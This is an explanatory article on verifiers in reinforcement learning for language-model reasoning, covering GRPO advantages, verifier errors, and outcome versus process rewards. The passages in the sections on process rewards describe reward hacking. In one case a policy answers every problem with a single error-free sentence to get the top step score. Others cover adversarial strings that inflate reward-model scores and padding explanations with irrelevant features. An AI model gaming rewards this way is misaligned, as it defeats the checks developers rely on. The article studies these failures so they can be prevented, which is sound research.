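# Verifiers for reinforcement learning on reasoning: language-model judges and programmatic checkers

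## What a verifier does in training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models to reason. A model attempts problems, an automatic verifier checks its solutions, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. Developers first used RLVR widely in mathematics and programming, where a stored answer or a set of tests is enough to check most solutions. They have since applied it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where checking is much harder.

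Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a problem, it writes out its reasoning, called the trace, and then a final answer. The trace and answer together make up one attempt, or rollout. The verifier turns each rollout into a reward. It may be a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or a second language model that reads the answer and returns a verdict. Either way, training has no other information about which rollouts were right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that training therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

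Whoever builds a verifier therefore has to work out whether it should check only the final answer or the steps as well, whether a program is enough or the task needs a language model, and how many mistakes training can tolerate. The answers all depend on how a single verdict affects training.

### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of training into four steps: sampling, scoring, normalising and updating. The policy first attempts the same problem several times, often eight or sixteen. It picks each word with some randomness, so the attempts differ, and some may succeed while others fail. The verifier then scores each attempt, or rollout, normally with 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.

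The third step turns these scores into advantages, which express how far each rollout's reward lies above or below that of the other rollouts on the same problem. The usual recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the rollout's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO derives, trains a second network to predict how well the policy will do on a problem. GRPO doesn't use that network and instead compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same problem.

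In the last step, the update raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can change the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Since the verdict covers the whole rollout, every token in it gets the same advantage. A mistake in the middle of a trace that ends in the right answer is therefore reinforced as much as the sound steps around it, unless the designer adds process rewards, which score the steps separately.

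With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula simplifies. If the verifier accepts k of the G rollouts in a group, each accepted rollout has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one has −√(k/(G − k)) (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If the verifier scores all eight accurately, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The two large pushes up and the six smaller pushes down add up to zero, as they do in every group. (Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which shrinks these figures to +1.62 and −0.54 and changes nothing else.)

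### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The table sorts 1,000 hypothetical rollouts, 300 of which have the right answer.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (300) | 258 true positives | 42 false negatives | Recall: 258/300 = 86% |
| Wrong answers (700) | 2 false positives | 698 true negatives | False-positive rate: 2/700 = 0.3% |
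| Rate | Precision: 258/260 = 99% | | |

A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are right, and its recall is the share of right answers that it accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested common rule-based checkers for mathematics and found precision above 99% but an average recall of only 86%. Recall minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, gives Youden's index, J. This score helps to predict whether training with a faulty verifier will still work.

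Error figures are easy to misread because different studies divide by different totals. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked at 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of them were right. This is the share of rejections that were right answers, which can differ greatly from the share of right answers that the checker rejects. In the table, right answers make up only 42 of 740 rejections, or 6%. If the same checker, with its recall unchanged, graded a stronger policy that got 800 of the 1,000 problems right, it would reject 112 right answers and about 199 wrong ones, so right answers would make up 36% of its rejections.

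### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

Suppose one of the two right answers in the earlier group of eight reads "180 minutes", while the stored reference answer is "3 hours". Huang and colleagues give this pair as an example of what rule-based checkers fail to match. The verifier now accepts only one rollout, whose advantage rises to +2.65, and the other seven each get −0.38. The update makes the rejected right answer and the reasoning that led to it less likely, as it does for the six wrong answers.

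If the verifier instead accepts both right answers and one wrong answer, the three accepted rollouts each get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77. The wrong answer is reinforced as strongly as the right ones, and each right answer is reinforced a quarter less than it would be with accurate scoring.

| What happened in the group | Accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | The same without dividing by s |
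|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, all scored accurately | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.750 / −0.250 |
| Two right, one of them rejected | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| Two right, one wrong answer also accepted | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +0.625 / −0.375 |
| None right, one wrong answer accepted | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| One right, and rejected | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The summed advantages of the two right answers give a rough measure of which mistake does more harm. The sum is 3.46 with accurate scoring, 2.58 with the false positive and 2.27 with the false negative, so by this measure the false negative does more harm. But the sum leaves out the wrong answer that the false positive marked as right, whose advantage rose from −0.58 to +1.29. If the policy can easily produce that kind of wrong answer again, later groups will contain more of it.

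A false positive has its greatest effect on a problem the policy cannot yet solve. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest the formula allows for a group of eight, and no correct answer is reinforced alongside it.

A lone accepted rollout's advantage is high partly because GRPO divides by s, which is small when a group is nearly unanimous. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this division as a source of bias, since it weights problems differently according to their difficulty, and proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant without it. Under Dr. GRPO, a lone accepted rollout has 1.75 times the advantage of an accepted rollout in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), a later open training recipe, also drops the division. It is less clear whether this changes results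 much. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model under several versions of the formula. Dr. GRPO did slightly better than the standard version in both of its runs, but the margins were no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

### Groups that teach nothing

When every rollout in a group gets the same verdict, every reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight is silent with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is about two thirds when p is 1/20. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates and estimated that 44% of groups would be silent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight from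 a small Qwen model and found that about 65% were silent. Xin points out that a silent group can still change the policy slightly, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies.

Hou's experiments show that a lack of contrast between rewards can stall training. Given only a description of the answer format, the untrained model solved 0.08% of grade-school word problems, so a group of eight answers had a 99.4% chance of containing no right answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, so about 80% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers and provide a training signal. From there, accuracy rose from a little over 20% to between 47% and 50% over 200 training steps.

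Verifier errors change which groups of rollouts provide a training signal. Xu and colleagues trained a model with eight rollouts per problem and had language models recheck the verdicts of a rule-based checker. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for only 35%. For the 15% of problems that make up the difference, the policy had produced a right answer that the checker rejected, so the training signal was lost. A false positive can have the opposite effect, giving an advantage to a wrong answer in a group that should have provided no signal.

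Unlike the single wrong verdict in the example, real errors also tend to come in clusters. If the reference answer is a fraction and the policy keeps writing an equivalent expression that the checker cannot parse, the checker may reject every right answer in the group. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between the errors within a group, with stronger clustering for square roots and intervals and almost none for answers with units. Some of this correlation may reflect hard problems, on which all eight rollouts are likely to go wrong in similar ways, and Xin did not separate the two causes. Still, a designer should not count on eight rollouts to average out a checker's mistakes.

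### Families of verifier

Gupta and Joshi group verifiers into families by how they test a response. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), which required rewards for several kinds of task, includes an example of each family.

Answer comparison is the simplest method. The verifier extracts the final answer from the rollout, standardises its format and checks whether it equals the reference answer. For mathematics, the study used math-verify, a program that can recognise equivalent expressions written in different ways. For one set of factual questions, the study required an exact string match.

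Execution-based verifiers run what the policy wrote. In the study, a program written for a short programming task counted as correct only if it passed every test case supplied with the problem. Proof checkers, which test whether a formal proof follows from its premises, are also execution-based verifiers. Answer comparers and execution-based verifiers are both ordinary code, and both are called programmatic checkers.

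The remaining family of verifiers is the language-model judge. For trivia, medical and science questions, the study used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. It received the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and answered YES or NO. The study withheld the policy's reasoning trace so that it could not bias the verdict. Such a judge can recognize that two phrasings mean the same thing, which is difficult to write into rules, but it is also a neural network with weaknesses that the policy may learn to exploit.

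Besides the checking itself, Gupta and Joshi list three sources of error: the reference answer may be wrong or incomplete, the step that extracts the final answer may pick out the wrong text, and the policy may have enough access to its environment to alter the verifier.

### Where the method came from

The name RLVR dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. Similar methods already existed, including fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions and reinforcement learning on the results of running code. Until then, developers who trained assistants by reinforcement learning mostly took the reward from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function. For grade-school word problems, the function compared the last number in the response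 with the stored answer. For instructions such as a required format, it checked directly whether the response complied. *Tulu 3* used PPO to update the model, but RLVR does not depend on a particular algorithm such as PPO or GRPO. The gains were modest. On the word problems, the smaller model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the larger one stayed at 93.5%. Adding a reward model's score to the automatic check made the results noisier.

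*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, sampled 64 rollouts for each question and scored them with a trained reward model. GRPO with rule-based rewards became widely known a year later through *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which reported training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate first. During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

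DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking during large-scale training, in which the policy raises its reward without doing the task better. Retraining the reward models also took a great deal of computing power and complicated training. For the later R1 model, the company did use reward models for general conversation, which has no answer key, but it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer exposure could lead to hacking.

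R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to two checks. The first tested the final answer, by comparing it with the reference or running code on test cases. The second tested whether the reasoning trace was between the required tags. Neither depended on whether the steps in the trace were sound.

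## What happens to wrong steps when only the final answer is checked

A policy can make a mistake and still reach the right answer. It may misread a quantity and correct itself a few lines later, make an error in a figure that the answer doesn't use, or make two errors that cancel out. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it is the same for such a rollout as for a flawless one. Training on outcome rewards can still favour good reasoning, but only to the extent that it leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning does.

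### One advantage for the whole trace

All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so how training affects a particular mistake depends on how often that mistake appears in accepted rollouts and in rejected ones.

Suppose a model samples eight rollouts for a word problem about a club that meets twice a week. Four rollouts misread this as once a week, and one of those four later corrects the mistake. A fifth gets the number of members wrong, but the answer doesn't depend on that number. The other three contain no mistakes.

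| Rollouts | Trace | Final answer | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No mistakes | Right | +0.77 |
| 1 | Misreads the problem, then corrects itself | Right | +0.77 |
| 1 | Makes a harmless mistake | Right | +0.77 |
| 3 | Misreads the problem and carries on | Wrong | −1.29 |

The misreading appears in one accepted rollout and three rejected ones, so its advantages add up to −3.10 and the update makes it less likely. The correction appears only in the accepted rollout and becomes more likely, and the harmless mistake becomes more likely by the same amount. If all four rollouts with the misreading had corrected it, every answer in the group would have been right, every advantage would have been zero, and the update would not have made the misreading less likely.

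### Learning from corrected mistakes

Reinforcing a mistake together with its correction might teach the policy to make the mistake. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this risk in pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. In *Physics of Language Models*, they trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a synthetic set of grade-school problems in which a program writes both the problem and a step-by-step solution. They created what they called retry data by inserting errors into some solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step. In each error, the solution started to compute a quantity before the quantities it depended on were known.

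Ye and colleagues trained one model on error-free solutions and another on retry data, in which each step had a 50% chance of starting with an error, the highest rate they tested. The training problems took at most 15 operations. On problems that took 23, the model trained on error-free solutions was 78% accurate and the one trained on retry data was 94% accurate. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one trained on retry data saw fewer problems. Excluding the erroneous words from what the model learned to predict made little difference.

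The models rarely copied the errors. With a 20% error rate in the training text, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct continuation was still the most likely one at each step. With a 50% error rate, they went back two to four times.

These conditions were favourable because every error was of one kind and a correct repair always followed at once. The skill was also hard to add after pretraining. When Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on retry data, accuracy did not improve significantly. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it took about as much data as the original pretraining. Reinforcement learning has a related limit, since it can only reinforce corrections the policy already makes occasionally.

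### Why sound reasoning gains on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a general argument that outcome rewards favour good reasoning. They call a trace "correct" if it is logically accurate and complete, but this section uses "sound" to avoid confusion with a correct answer. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, α the probability that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the probability that an unsound trace does. Their central assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that α is greater than β.

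The average reward on the problem is then m = pα + (1 − p)β. With a large group of rollouts, the average advantages under GRPO are:

sound traces: (α − m)/s = (1 − p)(α − β)/s

unsound traces: (β − m)/s = −p(α − β)/s

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first expression is positive and the second negative, so the update makes sound traces more likely on average.

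Suppose that 40% of traces are sound, that sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the standard deviation is √(0.48 × 0.52), or about 0.50. Sound traces get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.48)/0.50, or +0.84, and unsound ones get (0.2 − 0.48)/0.50, or −0.56.

Training still reinforces many unsound traces, which these averages don't show. Each right answer in the example gets +1.04 and each wrong one −0.96, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Unsound traces produce 12 of every 48 right answers, so a quarter of the rollouts that training reinforces contain bad reasoning. Sound reasoning gains only because unsound traces fail four times as often as they succeed.

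The effect depends on the reward tracking whether the final answer is correct. If the verifier accepted 48% of rollouts at random, sound and unsound traces would pass equally often, and both average advantages would be zero. If the verifier makes some mistakes, but they don't depend on the quality of the trace, the gap between the two pass rates is multiplied by J, the verifier's recall minus its false-positive rate. With the 86% recall and 0.3% false-positive rate from the earlier table, the average advantages in the example would shrink to about +0.73 and −0.49.

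The gap also narrows on easy problems, where unsound reasoning often reaches the right answer. If sound traces succeed 99% of the time and unsound ones 90%, their average advantages are only +0.22 and −0.15. Most groups of eight then contain no wrong answers, so the right answers in them get no advantage.

The proof applies to any property correlated with right answers, not just correct logic. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why traces grow longer during training. By the same formulas, a shortcut that reaches the right answer more often than careful reasoning would become more common, and careful reasoning would become less common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way when a model has picked up a bias in pretraining that happens to give right answers. Outcome rewards would then strengthen the bias.

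### Measuring soundness in trained models

Whether training makes traces sounder became part of a dispute over Pass@K, a common measure of the probability that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the right answer. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models (the versions before that training) on a single attempt, but that the base models did better when K was large. They took this to mean that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

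Wen and colleagues replied that Pass@K gives base models credit for lucky answers. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its answer is right and its chain of thought, or trace, is sound. If D of G sampled rollouts meet both conditions, the measure is:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Pass@K has the same formula, with the number of right answers in place of D. If four of eight rollouts have the right answer but only two of the four have sound traces, Pass@2 is 0.79 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.46.

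They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version of it trained by RLVR. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the base model caught up under Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier problem sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

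Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves and graded the traces as it ran. Among rollouts with right answers, the share with sound traces rose slowly from the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still had flawed reasoning. This fits the formulas above. Once nearly every answer to a question is right, its groups give no training signal, so an outcome reward can't improve the traces any further.

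All of these results depend on the grader, an eight-billion-parameter language model that evaluated each trace several times. Wen and colleagues were more careful than most such studies: they checked some of its verdicts by hand, mostly on hard problems, and reported results under lenient, majority and strict voting rules. Still, the grader's verdicts on the same trace sometimes differed.

A smaller study illustrates how weak such grading can be. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. They had GPT-4o label the mistakes in its traces as false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic slips or formatting errors. By these labels, about 85% of the problems that only the trained model solved had an error-free trace, as did up to 96% of those that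 the base model also solved. The base model scored 0% on the first group because the measure counts only traces with right answers, and it had none there. More seriously, GPT-4o's labels matched human ones only 57.8% of the time on a test set in which half the responses contained no error, so a grader that never reported a mistake would have done nearly as well. Samineni and colleagues conclude only that the traces became more consistent from one step to the next, and warn that this does not prove whole solutions were valid.

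### Right answers from invalid traces

Flawed traces with right answers are common on hard problems. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a 2024 benchmark, ProcessBench, where their rate reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. Newer models may do better, but natural-language proofs are hard to grade at any scale, so some researchers have turned to artificial tasks where a program can check every step.

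Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues returned to iGSM for this reason in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). They trained 124-million-parameter models to imitate only valid solutions with no unnecessary steps. Their checker tested whether each step used exactly the quantities the problem required, came in a possible order and had correct arithmetic.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace |
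|---|---|---|
| 15 (the longest in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Just over half of the invalid traces in the last row read well and contained no arithmetic errors. The checker found their faults only by comparing them with the problem, and usually the fault was a step that used the wrong quantity. The checker rejects such a step even if the wrong quantity happens to have the same value as the right one. A model is also more likely to reach the right answer by luck here than in ordinary mathematics, because there are only 23 possible answers and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

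The 31.6% figure is consistent with Wen and colleagues' argument. On the hardest problems, about 40% of all traces were valid and had the right answer. If almost every valid trace ended in the right answer, which the checker's design makes likely, then about 30% of the invalid ones did too. If these traces were all rollouts on a single problem, the valid ones would have an average advantage of about +0.85 and the invalid ones about −0.56, almost the same as in the worked example. Outcome rewards could therefore favour valid reasoning quite strongly even where nearly a third of right answers come from invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues did not test this, because they did no reinforcement learning.

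They also trained models on deliberately corrupted traces. A model trained on traces from other problems never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 82% of problems correctly within the range of difficulty it had trained on. The irrelevant traces evidently did not help, since a model trained to answer without a trace scored 87.6%. On harder problems, the model trained on irrelevant traces did about as well as always answering zero.

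Milder damage gave stronger evidence that a trace can be useful without being valid. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace, the resulting model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, even though none of its traces passed the checker. The model that wrote no trace solved 25%. The model trained on intact traces solved 98.8%, so valid reasoning still helped more than scrambled reasoning.

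The most direct evidence about reinforcement learning comes from mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grids. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the cells of a maze in order of their estimated total path length. A program could check whether a trace was valid, because the algorithm's rules fix what each entry may contain. Models trained only on valid traces often wrote invalid ones and still found a correct path. Models trained on mazes paired with traces from other mazes did about as well overall, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

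Valmeekam and colleagues then continued training with GRPO, using outcome rewards. The models found more correct paths, but their traces did not become consistently more valid, and in some cases became less valid.

Wen and colleagues' theorem would predict this result if α and β were nearly equal, and Valmeekam and colleagues did find little correlation between whether a maze model's trace was valid and whether its path was correct. The two papers therefore differ on which kind of model is typical. Wen and colleagues expect sound traces to lead to correct answers more often because pretraining on large amounts of text gives a model strong logical habits. The maze models had no such pretraining and learned only to imitate search records. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that draws on the maze work, suggests that such models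 may need only a consistent pattern to fit, since their accuracy dropped when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces but not when it was all of one kind. Large pretrained models probably behave more as Wen and colleagues assume, but natural-language traces can't be checked with the same certainty as maze traces.

### Rewarding the steps

The obvious remedy is a process reward, which scores individual steps. It is meant to provide a signal even when every answer in a group is wrong, and to distinguish useful steps from lucky ones.

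A program can score the steps if worked solutions are available. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, whose solutions list the intermediate calculations. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a stored calculation, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the stored solution. They compared it with an outcome reward and three mixtures of the two.

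| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy | Valid traces (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0 | 1.0 | 53.8% | 40% |

Scoring the steps raised accuracy by ten percentage points over scoring the answer alone. Palandye and colleagues also describe the resulting traces as more valid, but they measured only 22% as valid, compared with 40% under the outcome reward. The policy had learned to write long traces that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. Giving the final answer a weight of 0.1 raised the share of valid traces from 22% to 60%, though with 45 questions that is a difference of 17 traces.

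Most problems don't come with a stored list of steps, so developers use a process reward model, a neural network that reads the problem and the trace up to a given step and returns a score. Some estimate the chance that the trace will end in the right answer, while others estimate whether the step itself is correct. Since GRPO uses one reward per rollout, developers usually reduce the step scores to one number by taking the last, the lowest or the product.

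If the reward is the product of the step scores, the policy can raise it by writing fewer steps. A ten-step trace that scores 0.9 on every step earns 0.35, while a one-step trace with the same score earns 0.9. Using the lowest step score as the reward has a similar effect, because every extra step is another chance of a low score.

### How policies exploit step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 2024 AIME problems with process reward models as the only source of reward. With the first of these, Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. Low accuracy alone would be weak evidence of a problem with the reward, because AIME problems are very hard for a policy of this size, but the reward should not have risen so far while accuracy stayed so low.

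To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to problems from the 2025 competition rephrased without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from wording alone. The other 57% could equally come from better reasoning or from elaborate mathematical content that the reward model scores highly but that doesn't help solve the problem.

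The second process reward model, Qwen's seven-billion-parameter model, checks steps for errors, and Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy had dropped to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no errors, so the reward model gave it the maximum score.

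The Qwen model had previously seemed the more robust of the two. Tiwari and colleagues had searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Strings found for the small Skywork model raised its average score on unseen problems from 0.305 to 0.924, but the same method failed against Qwen's model. Resisting this attack did not protect Qwen's model from a policy that stopped doing mathematics.

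*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), which proposes a way to combine outcome and process rewards, measured how much exploiting process reward scores can reduce accuracy. One 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy was trained with an outcome reward and another with the product of scores from the same Qwen process reward model. The first solved 71.11% of GSM8K problems and the second 31.16%. With seven-billion-parameter policies the difference almost disappeared, at 92.33% and 92.00%. Stronger policies may be less prone to exploiting the scores, or may have had less to gain from it on problems they could already solve.

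Given these failures, DeepSeek-AI's decision to keep neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training looks sensible. But the failures don't show whether rewarding steps is a bad idea in itself, because the step scores were unreliable in each case. Testing that requires a task in which the steps can be scored without error.

### An exact check on the reasons

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built such a task from access policies, the rules a computer system uses to allow or block requests. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's authorization level. The language model must explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can check them all and find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine a decision.

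The exact reward combined precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of these minimal sets, and recall is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers. Suppose a system blocks a request because the user is unverified and the target is an outside domain. An explanation that cites only these two features scores 1 on both measures. One that cites all ten features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, which gives a combined score of 0.33.

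Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps under this reward and under several substitutes that require fewer resources, and scored all the results with the exact check. The policy scored 0.731 before training.

| Reward used in training | Final score by that reward | Final score by the exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check of the reasons | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
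| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Rewarding the reasons worked when the score was accurate, including on access policies the model had never seen. The second reward failed because it didn't penalize irrelevant features. The model learned to cite more of them, and in the later stages it cited eight features where three were enough. The recall-only reward also lacked this penalty, and the model exploited it in the same way.

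The outcome reward instead gave the policy little to learn from. There are only two possible decisions, and the policy already made the right one in almost every rollout, so the rewards did not differ within 137 of the 150 steps. The final score was slightly below the starting score, but the difference was within measurement error. This is an extreme case of a reward that does not distinguish good reasoning from bad. Faithful and unfaithful explanations both came with the right decision, so α and β were almost equal.

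In another run, a language model replaced the program that normally picked out the features each explanation cited. The policy ended at 0.865, level with exact scoring. The judge's errors rarely changed which of two explanations ranked higher, and ranking matters more than the absolute score when advantages depend on comparisons within a group. This is weak evidence about judges that grade whole traces, because it was a single run and the judge's task was narrow.

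When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, a second model and different settings, the reward with no penalty for irrelevant features again led to worse explanations than exact scoring in all ten runs, and the difference was clear in seven. But the gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the possible reasons they tested accounted for the change. The task also differs considerably from mathematics, since the policy explains a decision by listing its causes and does not have to derive anything step by step.

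### Using step scores only when the answers give no signal

Where no exact step check exists, a designer can still limit the damage from unreliable step scores. Agrawal and colleagues propose VeriGate, which relies on the answer check alone, as in ordinary GRPO, when a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the process reward model only when every answer in the group is wrong, which was the case for 45.6% of the problems in their main training set before training began.

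For those groups, VeriGate gives each step its own advantage. It adds the step's score to the scores of all later steps, so that a step gets credit for what it leads to, and compares the total with the average over all steps in the group. A policy therefore gains nothing from a trick that raises every total in the group by the same amount, but it could still gain from one that raises the scores of some rollouts more than others, such as a writing style that only some of them use.

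The gate accounted for most of the benefit. Adding only the gate to the process reward raised GSM8K accuracy from 31.16% back to 71.00%. The full method reached 72.10%, one point above the outcome reward alone. It also did better on a harder set of competition problems, scoring 27.7% compared with 15.1% with the small policy, and 45.8% compared with 42.2% with the larger one.

Agrawal and colleagues also looked at a selection of problems that the small policy had failed throughout the first pass of training. A second process reward model, which was not used in training, gave VeriGate's traces on these problems a score of 0.142, compared with 0.033 for traces from the ungated process reward. The researchers interpret this as a sign of better reasoning, but the policy answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly under both methods.

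## Whether the final answers have to be checked at all

Outcome rewards can favour sound reasoning even though many of the traces they reinforce contain mistakes. Flawed traces can also help in supervised fine-tuning, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's traces, even when nothing checks the final answers. The student can learn nearly as much from traces with wrong answers as from traces with right ones, as long as most of the steps are sound. Reinforcement learning depends much more on verification. Its reward has to carry some information about which answers are right, although not every answer has to be checked.

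### Fine-tuning on traces with wrong answers

Developers usually discard a teacher's solutions with wrong final answers before fine-tuning a student on the rest. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a four-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Using the math-verify program, they sorted the 48,000 solutions into 22,222 with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones, then fine-tuned four student models on each set separately.

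On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. That figure includes what the students could do before training. The students trained on wrong answers improved 94.7% as much as the others. Both figures combine two training objectives, and the table shows the results for the standard one.

| Student | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers | Share of the gain kept |
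|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

Llama lost the most, but under the other objective it kept 95% of the gain. Changing the teacher made little difference either. The four-billion-parameter student scored 38.5% after training on a Gemma model's traces with right answers and 38.4% after training on those with wrong answers. With much longer traces from the original teacher, it scored 46.5% and 44.4%, respectively.

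The wrong set was 16% larger than the correct one and drew more heavily on hard problems. Some of its answers were probably right, since math-verify rejects some correct answers. These differences could hide a modest benefit from correctness, but they are unlikely to account for nearly all of the improvement.

Yu and colleagues argue that students mainly learn how to organise a solution. In one of their examples, the teacher multiplies a long series of fractions in which most terms cancel. It recognises the pattern, writes out the terms and cancels them correctly, but starts one term too late and gets 503/2 instead of 502. The trace still gives a student a good method to imitate, despite the one mistake.

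Yu and colleagues tested the four-billion-parameter student on the same problems it had trained on. Training on wrong answers to those problems raised its accuracy from 13.1% to 34.6%, so the students had not simply memorised the wrong answers. Training on right answers raised it to 36.4%. Wrong traces also helped when right ones were scarce. A student trained on 512 right traces scored 20.4%, and adding five times as many wrong ones raised this to 26.4%.

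Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a competent teacher's wrong traces are often nearly correct, so their results apply mainly to local mistakes.

### When wrong answers do more harm

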